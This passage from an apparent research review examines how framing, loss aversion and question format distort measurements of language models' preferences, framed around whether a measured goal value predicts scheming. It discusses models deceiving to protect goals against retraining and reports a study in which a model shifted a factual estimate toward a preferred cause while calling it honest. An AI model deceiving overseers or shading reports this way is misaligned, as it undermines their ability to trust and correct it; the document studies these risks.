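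The two explanations lead to different conclusions about scheming. If the task changes the model's preferences, the value *G* that it places on a goal differs between tasks, and predicting deception requires measuring *G* in the task where the deception would occur. A *G* of 8 in a coding job and 4 in an essay could both be correct. If the task only changes the model's guess about what the writer wants, the measurement reflects an imagined writer's goals. The variation then isn't evidence that the model's own goals are weak or unstable, and those goals could be stronger or weaker than measured, or absent.

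The study's most striking result is also ambiguous in this way. In the school essay, Claude ranked an outcome in which "an AI system is prevented from autonomous replication and self-modification" above averting a death in most regions. This outcome concerns AI systems in general, and preferring it is closer to caution about AI than to a wish for self-preservation. A pupil writing an essay about technology might well prefer it too.

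Researchers could use the materials they already have to test whether a model's choices shift between contexts because its preferences change or because it is guessing what the text's author would choose. In each context, they could ask the model to predict what a typical author of the text would choose, and also to set the text aside and choose for itself. If the shifts matched the predictions and vanished when the model chose for itself, guessing would be the better explanation. If the model's own choices still shifted with the task, the case for a changed preference would be much stronger. The instruction to choose for itself also changes the wording, though, and a model might take it as a cue to sound neutral. If the shifts vanished, researchers would therefore need to check that the model still responds to the amounts on offer.

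## Gains, losses and ownership

A researcher can describe one outcome as something gained or as something lost, and can ask for its price as a buyer's or a seller's. People's answers depend on this choice. The usual explanation is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It says that people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, the state of affairs they treat as neutral, and not by the total they end up with. The value of a change x is

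v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

The exponents α and β are usually below 1, so each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. When it is above 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size.

### What loss aversion does to a tradeoff magnitude

Suppose that both exponents are 1 and that λ is 2.25, a commonly cited estimate for people. An outcome worth 100 units then matches a gain of $100 but a loss of only $44, because 2.25 × 44 is about 100. A researcher who offers a choice between the outcome and a bonus would report a price of $100, and one who asks for a payment would report $44. The same preference therefore yields two exchange rates between the outcome and money.

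With exponents of 0.88, the two prices are $187 and $75, so their ratio rises from 2.25 to 2.5. A given λ changes the price more when the exponent is lower.

The discrepancy can cancel when a researcher compares two outcomes using the same method. If a second outcome is worth 50 units, its price in the linear case is $50 by bonuses and $22 by payments, so the first outcome is worth twice as much by either method. But if the researcher prices the first outcome by payments and the second by bonuses, the prices are $44 and $50, and the order reverses.

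Willingness to pay is the most someone would pay to get a thing, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up once they own it. In the same example, giving up something worth 100 units counts as a loss of 225, so the seller asks for $225 while the buyer offers $44. If the buyer sees the money as a forgone bonus rather than a loss, the offer rises to $100. People usually ask for more as sellers than they offer as buyers, a pattern called the endowment effect. However, *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) cites recent evidence that this gap and loss aversion in gambles are decoupled in people, so a λ estimated from gambles may not predict the gap.

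### Framing or a different situation

Two questions differ only in framing if their options lead to the same final outcomes. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) uses such a pair from Kahneman and Tversky. In one question, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, you end up with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and gamble in the second.

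Whether the $100 and $44 prices pass the test depends on where the money comes from. If a prompt gives a model $100 and asks whether it would hand the money back for the outcome, the final positions are the same as in a choice between the outcome and a $100 bonus, so a different answer is a framing effect. If the model must pay from existing savings, it ends up $100 poorer than in the bonus question. That should hardly matter for a small sum, but it matters a lot for a large one. People can't pay more for a life-saving treatment than they have or can borrow, but there is no such limit on what they could demand to give it up. A gap between buying and selling prices is therefore not always an inconsistency.

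Some experiments described as gain and loss framing may change the outcomes as well as the wording. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on gambles. Its formula for frame consistency gives the highest score to a model that reverses its choice between the gain and loss versions. That makes sense if the loss version turns each possible win into an equal loss, because the better gamble then becomes the worse one. But winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, so inconsistency on this measure is not the same as a response to wording alone.

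### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing experiment is Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chooses between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one that has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. A second group reads the same programmes described by deaths, where either 400 people die for certain or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. About 50 percentage points more people chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's survey answers, shows an effect in the same direction on a scale from 1 (strongly favour the certain programme) to 6 (strongly favour the gamble). The average answer was 2.85 for lives saved and 3.84 for lives lost.

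This result does not depend on loss aversion. With value-function exponents of 0.88, and ignoring any distortion of the probabilities, the sure programme has a value of 106 and the gamble 93 when outcomes are described as lives saved. When they are described as deaths, the values are −195λ and −186λ, where λ is the loss-aversion coefficient, so the gamble is better for any positive λ. The effect comes from the shift in reference point and the curvature of the value function. A model could therefore show a large framing effect with a λ of 1, or a large λ with no framing effect.

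Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran the most direct test on models. They wrote four scenarios with 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm and hectares of forest in a wildfire. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and each model saw every version 30 times, with the order of the options randomised. In some conditions the model could first open up to four of seven cards with more details about the options. The analysis covered 11,519 choices. The table gives the share of safe choices without cards, and the percentage-point gap between the gain and loss versions with and without cards.

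| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

In four of the six models, the gap without cards is at least as large as the human one. Four models mostly took the sure option under gain wording and mostly gambled under loss wording. If their choices respond consistently to the amount, their indifference point, the sure number of survivors they treat as equal to the gamble, is below 200 under gain wording and above 200 under loss wording. The study doesn't show how far the point moves, because it offered only one sure amount per scenario.

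The cards are weaker evidence that more information removes the effect. Most of their details counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. The prompt's format also changed once cards were available. For GPT-4o mini, the gap grew from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four. Ordinary rewording also changed the gap. Without cards, it varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, across the original text and two paraphrases that kept every number and the gain or loss wording.

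Gain and loss wording also affects advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models high-stakes questions that presented the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The category of the recommendation changed in 32.4% of matched groups, more than the variation between repeated answers to one prompt would explain. Most changes involved an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals. This pattern would affect the measured strength of preferences more than their order, since a model that moves from a firm answer to an uncertain one still favours the same option, but less strongly.

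### Buying and selling prices

People's selling price for a good is usually above their buying price. Someone who would pay $4 for a mug and demand $5 to sell it wouldn't trade at prices in between. A model's selling price could also be above its buying price, or it could be below, which would be harder to defend. If a model would buy a mug for $5 and sell it for $4, someone could repeatedly sell it the mug and buy it back, gaining $1 each time.

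A model that guesses market prices would also produce such a gap, because a mug that somebody already owns is second-hand, and second-hand mugs sell for less than new ones. The gap would therefore not prove that the model values the mug inconsistently.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested ownership and loss wording in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in such an auction is to bid what the item is worth to you. Models from four families underbid by 2.67 on average. The shortfall grew to 3.44 when the prompt gave them an initial sum and described results as losses from it, and to 3.40 when it described the payment as a deduction from an endowment. Comparing willingness to accept with willingness to pay reduced the shortfall to 2.17, and gain wording reduced it to 2.51, but these effects were inconsistent. The item's value stayed the same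 throughout, so the changes are framing effects on a stated price. The changes were also the opposite of what the researchers expected from a simple account of loss aversion.

### Estimates of λ

Gambles that mix a possible gain with a possible loss allow a direct estimate of λ. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier study of people, and sampled each pair 256 times. They fitted a value function with the same exponent for gains and losses, and treated a fit as reliable if its average prediction error and explanatory power both met a threshold. The last column of the table converts each fit into the loss that would cancel a certain gain of $100.

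| Respondent | λ | Reliable fit | Loss that cancels a $100 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | yes | $4.50 |
| People (earlier study) | 2.63 | – | $24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | no | $28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | yes | $44 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | yes | $72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | yes | $287 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | no | $262,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | yes | $4.6 million |

The extreme rows don't describe real preferences. The researchers call 0.01 a boundary value, meaning the fitting program reached the limit of its permitted range, and the round 4.00 for GPT-5 mini may be another. Without those, the three remaining reliable fits still differ on whether losses weigh more or less than gains.

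The estimates also depend on how the prompt expresses uncertainty. The researchers replaced percentages with phrases, such as "highly likely", that each model treated as about equal to the numbers. Risk preference stayed fairly steady for most models, but λ shifted considerably.

Other methods produce less extreme values. Marks and Vollberg estimated values of λ scattered around 1, from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o mini weighs losses slightly less than gains in these gambles, yet its choices about the 600 units differed by 60 points between the two wordings. The two experiments measure different things, as the arithmetic of the disease problem implies. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Qwen3 models that reason before answering had a λ of about 1. For several models that did not reason, larger losses made the gamble more attractive, so λ can't be estimated from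 their choices.

Part of the spread comes from the earlier problem of separating the strength of a preference from noise. When every outcome in a question is a loss, λ multiplies all the values, so the fit can't distinguish loss aversion from consistent answers. Ge and colleagues got a fitted λ of 1,000 for several reasoning models, so they instead estimated how consistently a model chooses among gains and among losses. GPT-4.1 chose consistently among gains and almost at random among losses. If that fit is right, a researcher could find GPT-4.1's indifference point for a gain but not for the matching loss. Ge and colleagues advise caution about the exact parameters.

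### Textbook answers and unfamiliar items

Models are trained on text that describes these experiments and their results. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested the effect of such text by placing it in the prompt. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B decided whether to accept coin tosses that paid $6 on one side and lost between $2 and $10 on the other, with 100 sessions per condition. With no added text, GPT-4o's loss aversion coefficient λ was 1.09, so it accepted losses up to about $5.50. When the prompt included the abstract of a meta-analysis that put human λ at 1.96, GPT-4o's λ rose to 1.79, and it accepted losses only up to about $3.40. With an abstract that reported a human λ of 1.07, GPT-4o's λ was 1.04. Qwen's λ differed much less between the two abstracts, at 1.17 with the first and 1.05 with the second.

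The prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", so they may have been following that instruction when they answered like the people in the abstract. A companion experiment, which seems to have lacked the instruction, told the models how participants in an invented experiment had chosen. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after a report of loss-averse people and about 0.94 after a report of people who sought gambles. Changing the number of participants in the invented experiment from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference. Text in a prompt can change λ, but neither experiment shows that text in the training data does.

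Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, used unfamiliar items to test for recall. He gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, either the disease problem or an invented logistics failure with the same structure. In half of the conditions, the system prompt named the psychological effect under study. In the other half, the task appeared as routine work. He measured the framing effect as the share of sure choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, using about 160 answers per wording.

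| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented scenario | 2 points | 79 points |

The effect was smaller for the disease problem, but it should have been larger if the model had been reciting the published result. Unfamiliar items can therefore be evidence against recall of a particular text, but they can't rule out that the model has learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and produces that result whenever a prompt names one. Bose could not separate that from a general change in behaviour under testing, and he had only one invented scenario. The effect was also easy to reverse. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the model gambled more under gain wording than under loss wording.

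Framing may still have influenced the model at the two points without the name. It took the sure option nearly every time under both wordings, so the test could have missed a shift in its indifference point. A test with several sure amounts, some clearly worse than the gamble, would show whether the indifference point moved.

Chandramouli and Gernand's results are also evidence against recall as the whole explanation, since their prompts did not name the experiment and every model showed a gap of at least 23 points under both ways of assigning topics to wordings. Recall may still explain the gap that remained once models could read cards. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of that gap came from the outbreak worded as deaths, the scenario closest to the textbook problem. Without that topic, the gap with cards was at most 3 points. The explicit mention of deaths could also explain the remaining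 gap.

### Capability and reasoning

Whether framing effects grow or shrink as models become more capable seems to depend on their training. Bini and colleagues compared older and newer, and smaller and larger, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On questions about preferences, the newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 matched the human pattern on one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the newer and larger models gave less human-like answers. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences. *CogBias* (2026) reports that in two 2024 studies, models trained to follow instructions were sometimes more sensitive to gain and loss wording.

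Training to reason has the opposite effect in Ge and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost the same way whether the gambles were framed as gains or losses, while the framing affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 even more than it affected people. Comparisons between open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning suggested that this training was the cause. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles and ten replies per condition. The gambles were also over money, so models could calculate the expected payoff, which they can't do when deciding how much to give up for a goal. Chandramouli and Gernand's lives-saved comparison didn't include any reasoning models.

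### Goals

None of these experiments varied gain and loss wording for the outcomes that matter to claims about scheming, such as a model keeping or losing its current goals. Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates for lives from options that describe people as saved. If loss aversion were equally strong for every country, describing the same people as dying would leave the rates between countries unchanged, but it could change the rate between lives and money. Mikaelson and colleagues threatened models with deletion and offered them free time, but those are different outcomes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

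Loss aversion could change whether a measured goal predicts deception. In the earlier worked example, a model deceives when its goal is worth more than 5. If the model weighs costs and penalties 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the threshold rises to 11.25, and a measured value of 8 no longer predicts deception. But a model facing retraining might regard its present goals as something it already has and could lose. Protecting them would then avert a loss, the factor of 2.25 would apply to both sides of the inequality, and the threshold would return to 5. Predicting deception from a measured goal therefore requires knowing both the value of λ for the model's goals and the reference point it uses in that situation.

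## Stating a number compared with choosing between options

A researcher can measure how much a model values a life by offering it a series of choices between a life and a sum of money, or by asking it to name the sum. Asking for the sum takes only a few replies, while the other method can take hundreds of choices and a fitted curve. But several recent experiments have found that the two formats give conflicting results, sometimes even about which of two options a model prefers. If the results were consistent, a model that stated that a life was worth $5 million to it would choose the life over $4 million and $6 million over the life.

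### Why the formats might disagree

Psychologists explain some disagreements of this kind in people by scale compatibility, the hypothesis that a feature of an option counts for more when the answer uses the same units. Someone answering in dollars would therefore give extra weight to the dollar amounts in the question. *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* (Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, 1990) gives two reasons. Converting a feature into other units takes effort and introduces error, which may weaken the feature's influence. The scale of the answer may also draw attention to features on the same scale.

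In one study, 77 students saw the 1986 market value in dollars and the 1987 profit rank of 12 large companies. Half predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the rest predicted its rank by market value. Both groups should have put the companies in the same order, but the 1986 market value received 64% of the weight when students predicted dollars and 32% when they predicted ranks. When one company had the higher 1986 market value and another had the better profit rank, students who predicted dollars placed the first company higher 72% of the time, compared with 39% for those who predicted ranks.

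Slovic and colleagues suspected that people start from a number in the right units and then adjust it too little. In a second study, about course grades, the effect shrank but did not vanish when participants only had to pick the better student and so had no number to adjust. It is unclear whether mental effort has any counterpart in a language model, but a model could plausibly anchor on the dollar figures in a prompt.

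An invented example shows how scale compatibility could reverse a preference. One bet pays $10 with a 90% chance and another pays $30 with a 30% chance, so each is worth $9 on average. Suppose a model prices a bet that pays x with probability p at x·p^0.8, which gives the payoff more weight than the probability. It prices the safer bet at $9.19 and the riskier one at $11.45. Suppose also that the weights swap when the model chooses between the bets, so it picks the one with the larger x^0.8·p. The safer bet then scores 5.68 and the riskier one 4.56, so the model picks the bet it priced lower.

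When people choose between options, they tend to favour the one that is better on the attribute they consider most important, which is called the prominence effect. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people favoured that option more often when they chose than when they stated a monetary equivalent, and ratings fell between the two. For decisions without risk, the prominence effect was much stronger than scale compatibility.

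If a model treats lives as more important than money, both effects should make the price of a life inferred from its choices higher than the price it states. Its choices would lean towards lives, while its answers in dollars would give extra weight to the money. In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) found a similar pattern in people, whose choices favoured cleaner air while their stated payments favoured better consumer goods.

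A model's answer to an open question may also depend on which attribute it is asked to state. *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* reports that people's exchange rate between two attributes depends on which one serves as the currency, because they give the currency more weight. Suppose a model's choices imply that a life is worth $5 million, and that the model gives the currency 25% more weight. Asked how many dollars a life is worth, it would state $4 million. Asked how many lives $1 million is worth, it would state 0.16, which implies $6.25 million per life. A researcher could cancel the bias by asking both questions and taking the geometric mean of the two prices, here $5 million, provided the bias is equally strong in both directions.

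### Gambles that models choose but price lower

In 2026, a contributor to an online forum reported a preregistered test for such reversals in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The author called the accompanying paper a work in progress and asked readers to criticize the method, so the results deserve less weight than those of a finished study.

The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles. Each pair had a safer bet, with a higher chance of a smaller payoff, and a riskier bet, with a lower chance of a larger payoff. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two bets, gave a selling price for the safer one, and gave a selling price for the riskier one. With eight control pairs, three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten samples of each question, this came to 25,920 calls.

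The inconsistency rate is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices favour different bets. If c is the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and v is the share of price comparisons in which the safer bet gets the higher price, with ties split evenly, then

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

In the author's example, a model chooses the safer bet in 8 of 10 replies, so c is 80%. It prices the riskier bet higher 60% of the time, the safer bet higher 30% of the time, and the two equally 10% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly makes v 35%. The model chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher in 0.8 × 0.65, or 52%, of combinations, and does the opposite in 0.2 × 0.35, or 7%. Its choices and prices therefore disagree in 59% of combinations.

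Some of that could be chance, because a model that answered at random in both formats would give conflicting answers half the time. The paper therefore also calculates the smallest disagreement that the two shares allow, which is the gap between c and v. In the example the gap is 45%, so at least 45% of the model's choices must conflict with its prices. The table gives the averages for the main prompt format.

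| Measure | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Smallest possible inconsistency | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The 48.4% is close to the rate for random answers, but random answers would split evenly between the two kinds of conflict. About four in five of these conflicts went in the same direction as the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people in 1971.

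Most of the improvement from reasoning came from steadier answers. Total inconsistency fell by 17.7 points, but the minimum possible inconsistency fell by only 7.1. Some of that minimum is sampling error. By a rough calculation, with ten samples per question, a model with no real preference in either format would show a minimum of about 17%, but its conflicts wouldn't lean in one direction.

The controls rule out some simple explanations for the inconsistency. Inconsistency was low when one bet was clearly better than the other, so the models could compare gambles. The display order was balanced, no model refused outright, and only nine replies were unreadable. Inconsistency fell with more reasoning in all four models. It fell most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5.

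Scale compatibility is consistent with the direction of the conflicts, but the author notes that the models may instead have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversals. Asking for a selling price also treats the model as an owner, which might raise both prices, though it isn't obvious why it would raise the riskier gamble's price more. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models come close to maximising the expected payoff when they choose between gambles, but the forum experiment suggests that a model can choose in an orderly way and still give prices that conflict with its choices.

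The rate counts conflicts without measuring their size, so the experiment doesn't show how far a price moves. Some pairs had nearly equal expected values and no payoff was above $32.65, so a shift of well under a dollar could have reversed the order of some prices. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model's ranking of two similar options can change with the format.

### Yes/no votes and stated maximums

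In their river-tax study, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest yearly tax a household should accept, then had them vote yes or no on taxes in the same nine scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5's median stated maximums ranged from $575 to $1,650, and GPT-4o mini's ranged from $400 to $1,200. But when voting, Haiku accepted even the highest tax, $3,000, every time, and GPT-4o mini usually did. The difference in household income makes the conflict worse, because the stated maximums were for a household with an income of $100,000 and the votes were for one with $75,000, which should accept a lower tax.

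Haiku never voted no, so its votes imply a price at least 1.8 times its stated maximum, and possibly much higher. The prominence effect predicts a gap in this direction, with choices favouring the rivers and dollar answers favouring the money. But a habit of answering yes or picking the last option would produce the same gap, and could also explain the flat curves. Alexander and Kling plan to rerun the votes with the order of Yes and No swapped.

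A gap that large would be enough to bring a *G* of 8 below the threshold of 5 in the earlier example, although a household's river tax is very different from a model's own goals.

The stated maximum may not be the better measure, because a model can give a figure even when its votes do not change with the tax at all. When Alexander and Kling let the models reason first, the stated maximum was 2.8 times as high for Haiku and 2.3 times as high for GPT-4o. They did not ask for a maximum from the two newest models, whose votes responded clearly to the tax. The two formats' results differed most for the models whose votes gave no usable price, so the difference may well be smaller for newer models.

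Researchers can also infer a dollar value from choices among priced options, but that value depends on the format as well. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that make bookings for a client, varied how the options appeared and whether the model reasoned before answering. Across six models, these changes altered how sharply the models chose and the dollar values inferred from their choices, but not the direction of their preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* also found that its estimates varied widely when the question was paraphrased. Both results are consistent with models having a stable direction of preference but no stable dollar value.

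An open question also lets a model move its number towards an outcome it prefers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one run where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and working down to 36 million, while repeatedly calling the figure honest. Qwen and Gemini models were more open about aiming for the good outcome. These were factual estimates, but a model that expected its stated price to have consequences might adjust the price in the same way.

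### Whether one set of dollar values fits every answer

A model's stated numbers can also conflict with one another, even when the model makes no choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this for flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Six models read a short description of a user, such as a traveller whose main priority is a low fare, and estimated what that user would pay. The results therefore concern someone else's preferences, not the models' own.

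In an item question, the model states the highest price the user would pay for one item. In a pair question, it sees two items with their listed prices and states how much the second item's price would have to rise or fall for the user to be indifferent between the two offers. Ford and colleagues assume that an offer is worth the item's dollar value to the user minus its price. Under this assumption, if a model is consistent, a single dollar value for each item should reproduce its average answers to both kinds of question.

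In an invented example, flight A takes 8 hours and costs $300, and flight B takes 5 hours and costs $400. When prompted about each flight separately, the model estimates that the user would pay at most $350 for A and $500 for B. A would leave the user $50 better off and B $100 better off, so B's price could rise by $50 before the user was indifferent between the flights. When prompted with both flights together, the model estimates that B's price could rise by only $20.

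The researchers used two local tests, which look at one pair of offers at a time:

- The item test compares the pair answer with the difference between the item answers. Here it finds a disagreement of $30, or 9% of the flights' average price.
- The path test compares the pair answer with a route through a third offer. If the model replies that flight C's price could rise by $15 relative to A, and B's by $25 relative to C, the route gives $40, but the direct answer was $20.

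The global test finds the dollar values that come closest to all the answers and measures the remaining error. For the two item answers and the pair answer in the example, the best values are $360 for A and $490 for B, which miss each answer by $10. The researchers then simulated how much error sampling noise alone would leave if one set of values were correct, and rejected consistency when the real error was too large for noise to explain.

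They asked 300 questions 15 times each, across nine groups, each combining one kind of item with one user description. Five models failed the global test in all nine groups. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four, but it had the largest remaining error for both flights and hotels, so it probably passed more often because its answers were noisier. The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of the average listed price, followed by the results of the item test on 48 pairs of offers. A reversal means the two methods favoured different offers by more than sampling error would explain.

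| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Pairs that failed the item test | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

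The hotel errors are at least four times as large as the others. Part of the difference comes from the design, because the hotel fit had only three adjustable values for 23 questions, while the flight fit had 19 for 38. If the disagreements were random, this would explain a factor of only about 1.3. The hotel rooms also ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night. At those prices, a real user's budget could matter, in which case the assumption that only value minus price counts would fail. Some of the hotel disagreement may therefore be reasonable.

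The size of a disagreement was a poor guide to whether it changed the preferred offer. In 37 of the 72 hotel comparisons across the six models, the disagreement in the item test was at least a quarter of the average price, even at the low end of its margin of error, yet only one hotel comparison reversed. For flights, only 6 of 108 comparisons disagreed by that much, but 12 reversed. The hotel offers were probably so far apart in price and quality that even a large error rarely changed the order. The models therefore handled hotels best as judged by the number of reversals, but worst as judged by the size of the disagreements in dollars.

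Scale compatibility can't easily explain these disagreements, because both kinds of question ask for dollars. But an item question shows one item and no price, while a pair question shows two items together, each with a listed price, and a model might anchor on those prices. In Marks and Vollberg's study, models also rated gains and losses differently when they saw several amounts together. Ford and colleagues did not test what caused the disagreements, and they did not compare either kind of number with simple choices.

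The path test produced fewer failures, from 6% of comparisons for Qwen to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8, and few reversals. But the errors grew when the researchers divided a change in flight time or apartment size into more steps. With two steps, the sum of the steps differed from the direct answer by 5.7% of the price for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.3% for gpt-oss-120B. With 16 steps, the differences were 17.1% and 36.2%. This check used only four routes, but it suggests that adding up many small tradeoffs is an unreliable way to estimate a large one.

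### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

A rating from 1 to 10 is also a number, but unlike a dollar amount, it has no unit that ties it to anything else. Most recent comparisons of ratings with choices come from research on models as judges, in which a model either scores two texts separately or picks the better one. These comparisons measure judgements of quality instead of the model's own preferences, but they use the same items in both formats.

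*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings bunch near the top of the scale. Twelve judge models rated responses to 5,000 prompts. The better responses usually scored above 8 out of 10, and the worse ones scored only slightly lower. Bunching makes ties common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt had identical scores. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner, although the prompt allowed ties.

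A direct comparison may reveal a difference that the ratings hid, or it may create one that isn't there. The GPT-5 study supports the first view, because the comparisons improved the judge's decisions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) supports the second. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini gave the two responses in each pair scores that differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, respectively, and neither model clearly scored one set of responses above the other. When the same models had to pick a winner, their verdicts often changed on repetition. Both results could be right, since GPT-5 is a much more capable judge. Researchers can at least check whether a forced choice repeats before treating it as a preference.

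Ratings and choices can put outcomes in the same order but imply very different gaps between them. Suppose a model rates one outcome 8 and another 7.5, and chooses the first over the second in 95% of replies. The ratings are almost equal, but under the Thurstonian model with a combined spread of 1, the choices imply a gap of 1.64, more than a quarter of the range of utilities in the *Utility Engineering* study. The two formats can also disagree on the order. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes cases in which the lower-scored response wins the direct comparison.

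Comparisons have sometimes been more accurate than ratings when checked against an outside standard. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reviews a 2024 test by Raina and Gales, in which GPT-3.5 estimated the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Its pairwise comparisons correlated at 0.404 with the true difficulty, against 0.183 for its direct ratings. That model is long out of date. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) also points out that studies of one format often lack a proper comparison with the other.

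Betley and colleagues provide a rare check on models' own preferences rather than their judgements. They asked models for their stated preferences among leisure activities and, in a separate context, asked them to pick at random between two activities as a tiebreaker for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred. So in those models the two formats agree on at least the broad order of preference, even when the model is told to pick at random.

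## Forced answers, abstention and reasoning before the answer

Researchers who ask a model to pick an option or name a price assume that it has a preference to report. A forced choice hides the cases where it has none, because a model that may answer only A or B picks one anyway.

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between saving one life in Kenya and saving one in Peru. An indifferent model values the two equally. An undecided model has no settled comparison, perhaps because the question leaves out relevant information. An unwilling model avoids the comparison because its training discourages ranking people by nationality. All three reply with a letter, and the researcher fits utilities to the letters.

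If the model chose letters at random, the two outcomes would come out about equal. A consistent habit distorts the result more. Asking in both orders cancels a habit of picking the first option, but not a habit of favoring particular content. Suppose a model with no real preference picks Kenya in 90% of replies, whichever country comes first. Under the Thurstonian model with a combined spread of 1, that pair alone implies a utility gap of 1.28, which at a slope of 0.5 is an exchange rate of about 13 to one.

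Changing the amounts can expose the habit in an indifferent model. A model that values lives in both countries equally should pick two lives in Peru over one in Kenya, so its switching point can't be above two. But an undecided model may have no settled view for anything between one and ten Peruvian lives per Kenyan life. The habit then decides every question in that range, and the switching point comes out near ten. Mazeika and colleagues asked about many different numbers of lives, so a habit that only breaks exact ties can't explain a rate of ten to one. A habit in an undecided or unwilling model could explain it, and the answer letters alone aren't enough to tell that habit from a real preference.

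### What models do when they may decline

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models a way to decline and compared two rankings of the same 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The values come from LitmusValues, an earlier test whose developers drew them from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

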